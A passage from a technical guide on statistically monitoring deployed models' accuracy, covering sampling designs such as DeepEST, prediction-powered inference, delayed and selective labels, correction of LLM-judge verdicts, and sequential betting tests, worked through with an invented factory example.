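In their experiments, Neyman allocation became reliable when they used the stronger model's probabilities and calibrated them first. But they calibrated on a labelled half of each dataset, and a team monitoring a deployed network will rarely have so many current labels. They also warn that Neyman allocation can be much less precise than a proportional split when the data have shifted. A proportional split is the safer default because, with large groups, it can't be less precise than random sampling, even if the team chose the groups badly.

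More groups usually make the estimate more precise, but they make its uncertainty harder to measure. With ten groups of 20 labels, a group with a 2% error rate will probably have no errors in its sample, so the formula will count its uncertainty as zero. The team can merge such groups with similar ones when calculating the standard error.

### Unequal probabilities and confident mistakes

Instead of forming groups, a team can give every input its own selection probability. Suppose each draw selects input i with probability πᵢ, and zᵢ is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimated error rate from n draws in a window of N inputs is

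(z₁/(Nπ₁) + … + zₙ/(Nπₙ))/n.

An error on an input that was twice as likely to be chosen counts half as much in the estimate. The estimate is unbiased as long as every input has some chance of being chosen and the team records the probabilities.

Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. Suppose the network's confidence is 0.50 on the 2,000 uncertain parts and 0.99 on the other 8,000, and the factory draws parts in proportion to one minus that confidence. Of 200 draws, about 185 would be uncertain parts and only 15 would be from the other group, although that group contains nearly half of all errors. Each error found among those 15 adds 5.4 percentage points to the estimated error rate, while an error on an uncertain part adds 0.1. The estimates would average 18% over many samples, but their standard error is 6.5 points.

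If the network's confidence for the 8,000 parts had instead been 0.90, its true accuracy, the standard error would be 2.72 points, the same as for a random sample. The factory would also find 64 errors instead of 36. Sampling by confidence is therefore a good way to find errors without losing precision when the network is calibrated, but confident mistakes make the estimate unstable.

### How DeepEST searches for errors

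Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to find many errors while still estimating accuracy. In the version guided by confidence, it works as follows:

1. Choose one input at random and label it.
2. For the next input, search among likely errors with probability 0.8. Otherwise, choose at random from all the remaining inputs.
3. Label the chosen input and calculate q, the probability that this step would select it.
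4. Estimate the total number of errors as those found in earlier steps, plus 1/q if the new prediction is wrong. Divide by N to get an error rate.
5. Repeat until the labels run out, then average the estimates from all the steps.

The search in step 2 uses weights between each candidate and the inputs already labelled. When confidence guides the search, this amounts to choosing at random among the unlabelled inputs with confidence below 0.7. Other versions instead use surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual the network's internal activations are compared with those for its training data.

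If the factory's 2,000 uncertain parts are the ones below 0.7, each starts with a selection probability of 0.8/2,000 + 0.2/10,000 = 0.00042. Each of the other parts has a probability of 0.00002, which is 21 times smaller. With 200 labels, DeepEST would find about 87 errors, but its standard error would be about 4.4 points. If it searched half the time instead of 80%, it would still find about 68 errors, and its standard error would be 2.8 points, nearly as low as with random sampling. Guerriero and colleagues recommend tuning this setting for each network.

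They tested DeepEST on five combinations of network and dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The version guided by confidence found 2.3 to 23.5 times as many errors as random sampling, but its mean squared error was also 1.2 to 7.2 times random sampling's across the five cases, although the paper describes DeepEST's precision as close to that of existing methods and often better. A version that combined confidence with surprise adequacy was more precise than random sampling in three cases and less precise in two.

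### The DeepSample comparison

*DeepSample*, by the same researchers, compares DeepEST with seven other sampling methods on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. DeepEST and a two-stage method gave the worst accuracy estimates. The two-stage method first picks a group with many apparently risky inputs, then picks an input from that group. When it used the network's confidence to judge risk, its estimates jumped whenever the sample included a mistake made with high confidence, and in some cases its error was smaller with 50 labels than with 800.

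Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. Random sampling was among the top three in only 12, but it was the most stable, and its estimation error was always lowest at the largest sample size. It also found far fewer of the network's mistakes. With 200 labels on handwritten digits, random sampling found an average of 15 mistakes, compared with 38 for stratified sampling using confidence and 81 for DeepEST.

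A simpler method, which draws inputs with probability proportional to their apparent risk, found 70 errors on the digits. It was among the best three in 23 of 24 comparisons that considered both precision and the number of errors found. It suits a team that plans to retrain the network on the errors and can accept a somewhat less precise accuracy estimate.

### A replication on language models for code

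All the classifiers in *DeepSample* were image networks. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested whether *DeepSample*'s findings also hold for language models that classify computer code. It compared 13 sampling methods on 17 fine-tuned models, with 30 repetitions for each model. The models performed three tasks: recognising code fragments that do the same thing, finding security vulnerabilities, and finding code that its developers had admitted needed improvement (technical debt).

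The table shows results for 200 labels. Every method except random sampling uses confidence. Each cell gives the root mean squared error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, followed by the number of errors found.

| Method | Duplicate code | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5; 41 | 3.4; 80 | 3.4; 77 |
| DeepEST | 5.6; 76 | 8.2; 102 | 8.5; 95 |
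| Probability proportional to risk | 2.6; 44 | 3.2; 89 | 3.7; 83 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 4.7; 51 | 4.4; 92 | 4.1; 79 |
| Stratified, K-centre groups | 1.9; 42 | 2.8; 80 | 3.1; 76 |

DeepEST again found more errors than random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were more than twice as far off. They were typically wrong by 8 points, so they are little use to a factory with a 5-point tolerance.

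The K-centre method was the most precise of these on all three tasks. It chooses group centres whose risk scores are as far apart as possible, assigns each input to the nearest centre, and samples at random within each group. This ensures that the sample covers inputs with high, medium and low risk. Across all the guiding scores and sample sizes, it and a similar method had the best average ranks for precision. The K-centre method found hardly any more errors than random sampling, so a team that wants to find many errors needs another method.

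On vulnerabilities, the error fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1 points. With 30 repetitions, the measured error for one model is uncertain by about 13%. The improvement was larger on duplicate code, where 200 labels from K-centre groups were as useful as roughly 350 random ones.

Stratified sampling with Neyman allocation did worse than random sampling here, although it had been among the best methods in *DeepSample*. The choice of guiding score probably explains much of this. *DeepSample*'s version of the method gives more labels to groups where the score varies more. If nearly all inputs in a group have a confidence of 0.99, the group gets few labels even if many of its predictions are wrong. When Asgari and colleagues used a form of surprise adequacy instead, the method's errors fell to 1.9, 2.2 and 2.9 points, lower than random sampling's on every task.

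The replication treated standard test sets as production data, so it doesn't show how the methods perform after a shift. A team that suspects a shift has less reason to trust any score that guides the sampling, so random sampling or a proportional split is the more cautious choice.

### Correcting machine labels with a few true ones

Another way to reduce human labelling is to have a second model label many inputs and people label only a few. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) describes prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to measure the bias of the machine labels, then subtracts that bias from the accuracy estimated from the machine labels.

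Give each input a true score of 1 if the network's prediction matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Its machine score is 1 if the prediction matches the second model's label. The estimator, in the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

estimated accuracy = λ × (average machine score on inputs without human labels) + average of (true score − λ × machine score) on inputs with human labels.

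The number λ determines how much the estimate relies on the machine labels. At λ = 0, the estimate is the accuracy on the human-labelled sample.

Suppose the factory has inspectors label 200 random parts from its window of 10,000, has a second model label all the parts, and sets λ to 1. On the 9,800 parts without human labels, the second model marks 85% of the network's predictions as correct. On the 200 inspected parts, it marks 86% as correct, but the inspectors mark only 83%. The second model's figure is therefore 3 points too high on the inspected parts, and the corrected estimate is 85 − 3 = 82%.

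For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the machine labels are poor, because the human-labelled sample measures their bias in the same window. The accuracy estimators described earlier lack this protection. If the new coating leads the second model to pass the same cracked parts as the network, the estimate becomes less precise but not systematically too high. This depends on the human labels being a random sample of the current window, since last month's labels would measure the bias at that time, which may have changed.

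### When machine labels save work

The savings depend on how closely the machine scores follow the true ones. The table compares two hypothetical labellers for the factory's 82%-accurate network, each used with 200 human labels and 9,800 machine labels. The better one flags 60% of the network's errors and 5% of its correct predictions, so it labels about 89% of parts correctly. The worse one flags 50% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions, so it labels about 75% of parts correctly.

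| Invented factory | Standard error with λ = 1 | Standard error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.72 points | 2.72 points |
| With the better labeller | 2.39 points | 2.20 points |
| With the worse labeller | 3.55 points | 2.62 points |

With λ = 1, the worse labeller makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) also warns that poor machine labels can increase the number of true labels needed. The best λ, about 0.63 for the better labeller and 0.23 for the worse one, prevents this by giving the machine labels less weight.

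In practice, the team has to estimate the best λ from its labels. Eyre and Madras (2024) found in *Regression for the Mean* that when human labels are scarce, the tuned estimator can do worse than using those labels alone, because the estimate of λ is too noisy. A team with only a few dozen labels could instead set λ using data from earlier windows, since the accuracy estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance.

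*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) measures savings by how many human labels would give an equally narrow interval without machine labels. For the factory, 200 human labels combined with the better machine labeller give an interval as narrow as about 305 human labels alone would. With the worse labeller, the equivalent is about 215.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that such savings are limited. Even with unlimited machine labels and the best λ, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the true and machine scores. They prove that this factor can't exceed 2 if the machine labeller is no more accurate than the network it checks.

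In the factory example, suppose the second model is also 82% accurate and, in the best case, never makes a mistake on the same part as the network. The two models then disagree on 36% of parts, and the network is right on half of those. A disagreement therefore doesn't show which model is wrong, so the inspectors still have to find out. Even in this best case, combining 200 human labels with the second model's labels gives an estimate of the network's accuracy only about as precise as 328 human labels would give alone.

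In experiments with language models, Dorner and colleagues found that the method reduced the human labelling needed by more than a factor of 2 only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. This limit matters less for a factory than for anyone evaluating the newest models. The factory's inspection network may be small because it has to be fast, and a larger, slower model could label the photographs overnight. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used the estimator for continuous checking in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, and got earlier alarms with more accurate labellers.

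Machine scores need the correction even when they closely agree with human scores. Dorner and colleagues show that if the two agree on a share r of inputs, the uncorrected machine estimate can be wrong by as much as 1 − r. A machine labeller that agrees with the inspectors on 89% of parts could be off by 11 percentage points, more than the drop the factory is trying to detect.

The network's accuracy matters too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies a related correction for language models that grade other models' answers. The correction's advantage over human labels alone is greatest when the model under test is right about half the time, and grows with the grader's accuracy. For a network that is 98% accurate, even a good labeller may flag more correct outputs than wrong ones.

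The factory can't reduce human labelling by using the inspection network's own predictions as machine labels. Every prediction would match itself, so every machine score would be 1 and the formula would reduce to the human labels alone. The factory could instead use the network's confidence as the machine score, which Fogliato and colleagues note is an established survey method called the difference estimator. With calibrated confidence, this method gave about the same precision as a proportional stratified sample, and combining the two improved precision very little. A second model is therefore worth adding only if it can detect errors that the network's confidence doesn't already indicate.

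Suppose an inspection costs €2 and a machine label costs €0.01. Labelling the other 9,800 parts by machine costs €98. The better labeller gives the same gain in precision as about 105 more inspections, which would cost €210. The worse one matches only about 15 more inspections, which would cost €30, so the factory would gain more precision by spending the €98 on 49 more inspections.

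## Working with late, selective or machine-made labels

Many teams measure accuracy with labels that their work already produces, such as returned parts, repaid loans or the outputs of another model, instead of paying to label a random sample. These labels are cheap and plentiful, but they may arrive late, cover only some decisions or contain errors, so even a large number of them can give a wrong estimate of accuracy.

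### Late labels and cohorts of equal age

Leest and colleagues note that customer churn becomes visible only after a period of inactivity, and confirming fraud may require a manual investigation. Until these outcomes are known, a team that counts every case without a complaint as a correct prediction will overestimate accuracy.

Suppose the invented factory's customer returns every defective part it receives, 30% within 30 days, 70% within 60 and all within 90. The customer then adopts the stricter definition of a defect without announcing it.

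| Returns per 1,000 parts made | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| After the change | 42 | 98 | 140 |

Thirty days after the change, the factory has received 42 returns per 1,000 new parts, compared with 60 per 1,000 older ones. If it also counts the 40 sound parts per 1,000 that the classifier wrongly rejects, accuracy appears to have risen from 90% to 91.8%, when it has actually fallen to 82%.

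The factory should instead compare cohorts of equal age. A cohort is all the parts made in one period, and its age is the time since then. At 30 days, the new cohort has 42 returns and the old one had 18, a difference of about three standard errors. Dividing 42 by 30%, the share of returns expected by that age, gives a projected total of 140 returns, with a 95% interval of about 98 to 182.

Comparing returns at a younger age gives an earlier warning but fewer labels. If 10% of returns arrived within ten days, the factory would be comparing 14 returns with 6, a difference that could still be due to chance. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model.

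Comparing cohorts at equal ages works only if labels keep arriving at the same pace. If the customer began checking parts twice as fast, 42 returns would arrive within 30 days instead of 18, although the total would still be 60. The gap between the cohorts would close by day 90, so the factory could recognise the change by waiting.

The first labels to arrive also tend to come from unrepresentative cases. Suppose half of all frauds are obvious and the rest subtle, and a network detects 90% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones, or 65% overall. After a month, customers have reported 80% of the obvious frauds but only 20% of the subtle ones. Among reported frauds, the network's detection rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%. If the network then gets worse at subtle frauds and detects only 10% of them, its true detection rate falls by 15 points, to 50%, but the one-month figure falls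 by only 6, to 74%. Even a comparison at equal age can therefore understate a decline.

### Monitoring before the labels arrive

Solozobov also tested how much a team can learn while it waits for labels, using 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a logistic regression model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five later 30-day windows. The monitor combined three signals that need no labels (the model's scores, 52 input features and the model's uncertainty) with the share and age of the labels received so far. It produced a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the evidence about the model.

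Solozobov then altered the five windows in three ways. An alteration counted as detected if it lowered the window's score by more than 0.05.

| Alteration | Windows in which the monitor detected it | Model's F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Noise added to three features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise added and some labels changed | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, features unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

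The monitor always detected noise, the least harmful change, but never the altered labels, the most harmful one. It could not have detected the altered labels, because they had no effect on any of its three signals. The successes are also less impressive than they look. In the first window, the noise hadn't reduced F1 (0.179, against 0.178 without it), so an alarm there would have been false. A real team also has no unaltered copy of its data for comparison, and even without any alteration the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five windows, largely because labels became older and scarcer.

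Solozobov proposes four further signals, including customer complaints and estimates from early labels, but didn't test them. These two could reveal some concept shifts because they carry information about outcomes. To detect the shifts they miss, Solozobov recommends regular checks against true labels.

### Labels for only some decisions

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, and a fraud team may investigate only the transactions its model flags. The factory would have similarly selective labels if it checked only the parts its classifier passed, or only those it rejected. The table shows what it would find when label shift raises the share of defective parts from 20% to 50%.

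| Invented factory | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all parts | 90% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy on passed parts | 93% | 76% |
| Accuracy on rejected parts | 78% | 93% |

If the factory checked only rejected parts, it would conclude that accuracy had risen by more than 15 points. Rejections would be correct more often only because more parts were defective. If it checked only passed parts, it would overestimate accuracy before the shift and underestimate it afterwards. Checking more parts from the same group would not correct either error.

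The remedy is to audit a random sample of both passed and rejected parts. If the factory samples the two groups at different rates, it can weight the results as in a stratified sample. At €2 per inspection, an audit of 200 parts costs €400.

An audit costs a lender much more, because the lender has to approve loans it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it lends €5,000 each to 200 randomly chosen applicants its model rejected. If 30% default and the lender loses half the money on each of those loans, the audit costs €150,000 before interest. The lender could reduce this cost by making smaller loans for the audit, but it would then have to assume that people repay small and large loans equally often.

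### Predictions that change the outcome

In medicine, a correct warning can look wrong because doctors acted on it and prevented the predicted outcome. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. A network warns about 150 patients, including 80 of these 100. It is wrong about the 70 other patients it warned about and the 20 it missed, so its accuracy is 91%.

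Doctors then treat half of the patients with warnings, and the treatment always works. If 40 of the treated patients would have deteriorated, their warnings now count as false alarms. Measured accuracy falls to 87%, and the share of deteriorating patients that the network detects appears to fall from 80% to 40/60, or 67%. The network is as good as before, and both figures fell only because treatment prevented the deterioration it had predicted.

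The bias can also raise measured accuracy. Suppose the network predicts death instead, with the same numbers, and doctors treat patients with a poor prognosis less intensively. If 20 of the 70 patients with wrong predictions die as a result, those predictions are counted as correct, and measured accuracy rises from 91% to 93%.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated the first effect with a published model based on hospital records. The researchers assigned treatment to some flagged patients who had not received it, and assumed that it prevented some of their bad outcomes. The measured AUROC fell further as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictive ability had not changed. The researchers warn that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works. Treatment prompted by warnings could also explain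 part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured in systems that warn of deterioration and sepsis.

A hospital can first test whether the predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test that gives a yes-or-no answer from a set number of cases but doesn't show how large the bias is. Its appendix suggests repeating the test because the answer may change over time.

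To measure accuracy without this bias, the hospital can hold back the warnings for a random group of patients, who receive ordinary care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data of this kind. However, holding back warnings can harm the patients in the group. In the invented hospital, warnings prevent 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, so holding them back for 100 patients would allow about four preventable deteriorations. Only about ten of the 100 would deteriorate, so the measured detection rate would be uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. With 1,000 patients, the uncertainty would fall to about 8 points, but there would be about 40 preventable deteriorations.

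Causal adjustment uses the patients whom doctors did not treat. In the example, 75 of the 150 patients with warnings received no treatment, and 40 of them deteriorated. If doctors chose whom to treat without regard to patients' true risk, the hospital can count each untreated patient twice. This gives 80 deteriorations among 150 warnings and the correct accuracy of 91%.

However, doctors usually treat the patients they are most worried about, and they may rely on unrecorded signs. If 60 of the 75 treated patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and only 20 of the untreated ones did, the adjustment gives 87%, which is better than the unadjusted 85% but still 4 points too low. If doctors treated every patient with a warning, the adjustment would be impossible because there would be no untreated patients with a warning to count twice.

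The hospital must also know who received treatment because of a warning. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* describes recording this as often impractical, especially in the UK. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists other ways of monitoring for cases where hold-out groups are too difficult. One of them, CB-PDD, is meant to distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions from other drift.

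### Correcting the verdicts of a judge model

Free-text answers have no fixed list of correct labels, so teams often ask a second language model, called a judge, to mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose the invented factory uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and its judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a is the true accuracy, s the share of right answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong ones, the share of all answers it passes is

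q = s × a + f × (1 − a).

Here the judge's figure is q = 0.30 + 0.65a, where a is accuracy. When accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, the judge's figure falls only from 88.5% to 83.3%. An alarm set for a 5-point drop in the judge's figure would not go off until accuracy had dropped by 7.7 points.

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (q − f)/(s − f).

With q at 83.3%, the corrected accuracy is (0.833 − 0.30)/0.65 = 82%. The correction has the same form as the earlier calculation of the factory's defect rate from its reject rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the judge's raw figure is too high when accuracy is below f/(1 − s + f) and too low when it is above. For this judge, that threshold is about 86%.

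The factory has to estimate s and f from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers labelled, the 95% interval around 82% extends about 5.9 points either side, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. Having people label 200 random answers, without using the judge, would give a narrower interval of 5.3 points either side. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on direct human labelling, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

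The judge becomes worthwhile when the factory can reuse its 200 labels, which it can do only if s and f are the same in both windows. With 10,000 judged answers in each window, the estimated 8-point fall would have an interval of about 1.9 points either side. With 200 new human labels in each window and no judge, the interval would be 6.8 points either side.

### When the judge's own error rates change

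The next table applies the correction with the old rates, 95% and 30%, to windows in which the judge's true rates may have changed.

| True accuracy | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Judge's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 90% |
| 82% | 95% | 30% | 83.3% | 82% |
| 82% | 95% | 59% | 88.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% | 83% |

In the third row, the model's mistakes have become more convincing, and the judge passes nearly twice as many of them, which completely hides the fall in accuracy. In the last row, a slightly stricter judge makes accuracy appear to fall by 7 points when it has not fallen. The error in the corrected figure equals the error in q divided by s − f, so the error is much larger when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

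Some judges are that poor. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check comments that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% has an s − f of 0.21, so its accuracy estimate would fall by only 1.7 points if true accuracy fell by 8. It would still agree with human experts on about 91% of comments, because only about 7.5% were invalid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide a small difference between s and f. Newer models may do better, but a team can find out only by testing its judge on wrong answers.

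Taking a vote among judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in the same jury. Jain and colleagues instead rejected a comment when at least four of their 14 judges objected. After they repaired missing outputs, the largest error in estimated quality was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. They reduced it to 1.2 points by estimating each judge's error rates from human labels for five of the models that wrote comments. That method assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it marks.

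This assumption can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (s − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). The judge's raw figures put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The prediction-powered estimator, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points rather than the true 4.8.

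On mathematics questions, s − f did not differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically equal. So the factory should remeasure the judge's error rates whenever it updates the model that answers customers, even if the judge stays the same.

### Checking the judge during use

The judge can change too, because its provider may release a new version or someone may edit its instructions. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured both effects by scoring the same outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing one Gemini model with another raised the average score on some criteria by as much as 0.07. Giving the same model a stricter prompt lowered it by up to 0.15 for assistants' answers and 0.23 for summaries.

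Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers with human labels that the current judge repeatedly rescores. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change of Gemini model in all 60 simulated runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of text.

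An anchor set can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge's scores can stop matching people's because it is given new kinds of cases. In this situation, shown in the third row of the table above, the judge would score the old anchors exactly as before, so people have to label current answers to detect the problem.

In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe how Netflix checks an LLM judge against human raters. The judge evaluates short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. Each week, Netflix samples about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater on any of three measures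 of agreement.

No alert occurred during a five-week test, which is modest evidence that the judge was stable, because five weeks is short and a weekly sample may contain few bad explanations. If a sample contained 30 bad explanations and the judge caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 14 percentage points. The alert rule allows the judge more errors when the raters disagree more. This avoids counting difficult cases against the judge, but it could hide a decline in the judge's performance on those cases. The raters also found problems that the agreement figures did not reflect, such as explanations that met every criterion but were confusing. Netflix's experts revised the guidelines when such problems recurred.

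A team that labels a fresh random sample in every window can use the prediction-powered estimator, which doesn't require the judge's error rates to stay the same. A team that can get human labels only every few months has to rely in between on the error rates it last measured. An anchor set would help it detect a new judge version, but not mistakes that had become more convincing to the judge.

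## Checking continuously without accumulating false alarms

A monitor that tests accuracy every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each daily test in the invented factory has a 5% false alarm rate and the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 normal days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, a false alarm is practically certain.

Pooling the labels from all earlier days slows the build-up of false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data, but it doesn't stop it. If the error rate is exactly at the limit, a test repeated after every label at a fixed 5% level will still eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a 10% level and up to 1,000 observations. An ordinary confidence bound had a false alarm rate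 near 10% when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but the rate soon rose well above 10% when they rechecked the bound as data arrived.

Li found the same problem when monitoring language-model judges. A rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of simulated runs on assistants' answers and 67% of runs on summaries, although nothing had changed.

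The factory could apply the Bonferroni correction and divide its 5% equally among the checks, so each of 30 checks gets 0.17%. If monitoring has no end date, the factory can give check number i a share proportional to 1/i², so the first check gets 3.0% and the thirtieth only 0.0034%. This controls false alarms, but later checks need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections gave looser bounds than methods built for continuous use.

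### The betting test

The betting test accumulates evidence in a way that remains valid however often the factory looks at it. The factory chooses a tolerated error rate τ and starts with one unit of evidence. After each labelled part, it multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(loss − τ),

where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The number λ is the stake, between 0 and 1/τ. The factory must choose each stake before seeing the label, but it can use all earlier labels to do so.

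If the error rate is at most τ, loss − τ averages zero or less, so the evidence can't grow on average, whatever the stake. Suppose the factory stops as soon as the evidence reaches 20. The evidence is never negative, and its average when the factory stops can't exceed the starting value of 1. If the evidence reached 20 with probability above 5%, that average would be more than 1. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if monitoring never ends. This result is called Ville's inequality.

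Suppose the factory wants a warning before accuracy reaches its 85% minimum, so it sets τ at 12%. The true error rate is 18%. The best stake maximises the average growth in the logarithm of the evidence:

0.18 × ln(1 + 0.88λ) + 0.82 × ln(1 − 0.12λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = (0.18 − 0.12)/(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.568. Each error then multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.932. The logarithm of the evidence grows by about 0.0151 per label and must reach ln 20, or 3.00, so an alarm takes about 200 labels on average, to first order. With τ at 15%, the same calculation gives about 890 labels, because the true error rate is only 3 points above the limit.

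The factory doesn't know in advance that the error rate will be 18%, so it may not choose the best stake. Half the best stake would raise the average from 200 labels to about 260, and twice the best stake would raise it to about 660. At three times the best stake, the evidence would usually shrink even though the error rate is above the limit. A stake somewhat too small is therefore safer than one too large. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives rules for adjusting the stake using earlier observations. A poor rule delays the alarm but doesn't increase false alarms.

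*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the losses of deployed models. The test runs in parallel for many possible decision thresholds, such as the score above which a system flags an outlier, and a threshold is marked unreliable when the evidence against it reaches the limit. The false alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover the whole procedure if a team keeps switching to whichever threshold still looks safe.

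### Changes after a long normal period

While accuracy is 90%, the factory's evidence shrinks by about 2.3% per label. After 4,000 normal labels, it is down to about 10⁻⁴⁰. If the error rate then rose to 18%, the evidence would need about 6,300 more labels to reach 20.

The factory could reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This is equivalent to starting a new test at every label and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but if each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 labels, the factory would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 10,000. It would then detect the rise to 18% about 610 labels after it happened, however late that was.

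If the factory wants to keep the probability of any false alarm below 5%, it can instead divide its one unit of evidence among tests that start at different times. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use this idea to monitor unlabelled inputs. They give the test that starts at input s a share of

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)),

and these shares add up to 1. With the same shares, the factory's labelled test would need about 1,050 labels after 4,000 normal ones, instead of 6,300. Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth in the delay is unavoidable. Any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm must, in general, take longer to detect later changes, with a delay that grows at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

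### Confidence sequences and supervised risk monitoring

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, such that every interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α for the whole series. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct one by running a betting test for every possible error rate. The interval at any moment consists of the rates against which the evidence has not reached 1/α.

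If the factory finds 36 errors in 200 labels, even the best fixed stakes chosen in hindsight rule out only error rates below about 12%. An ordinary one-sided 95% bound, valid for a single check, would rule out rates below 13.5%. The first limit is about 1.5 points lower because that method allows a check after every label.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to compare current errors with those before release. Their method, which later work calls supervised risk monitoring, has three steps:

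1. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate in the reference data.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound on the running error, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the total false alarm probability is at most 5%. The labels may arrive late or in batches, and the distribution may keep changing.

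Uncertainty about the reference data makes it harder for the factory to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose its upper bound on the old error rate is 12%, because it tested only 1,000 parts. With a 5-point tolerance, it can't raise an alarm until the lower bound on the running error exceeds 17%. If the true rate is 18% from the start, this takes more than 10,000 labels, to first order. With 10,000 reference parts, the upper bound would be about 10.6%, and about 1,750 labels would be enough. The factory could also use a fixed limit, such as 15% error, which doesn't depend on the reference estimate.

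Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred the digits, drew zigzag lines on them, or moved them within the image. Only moving them was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes. In another experiment, a network returned a set of possible labels for each image. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the share of sets without the correct label by more than the 5-point tolerance. The monitor could avoid raising alarms for the other changes because it measured errors instead of differences between images.

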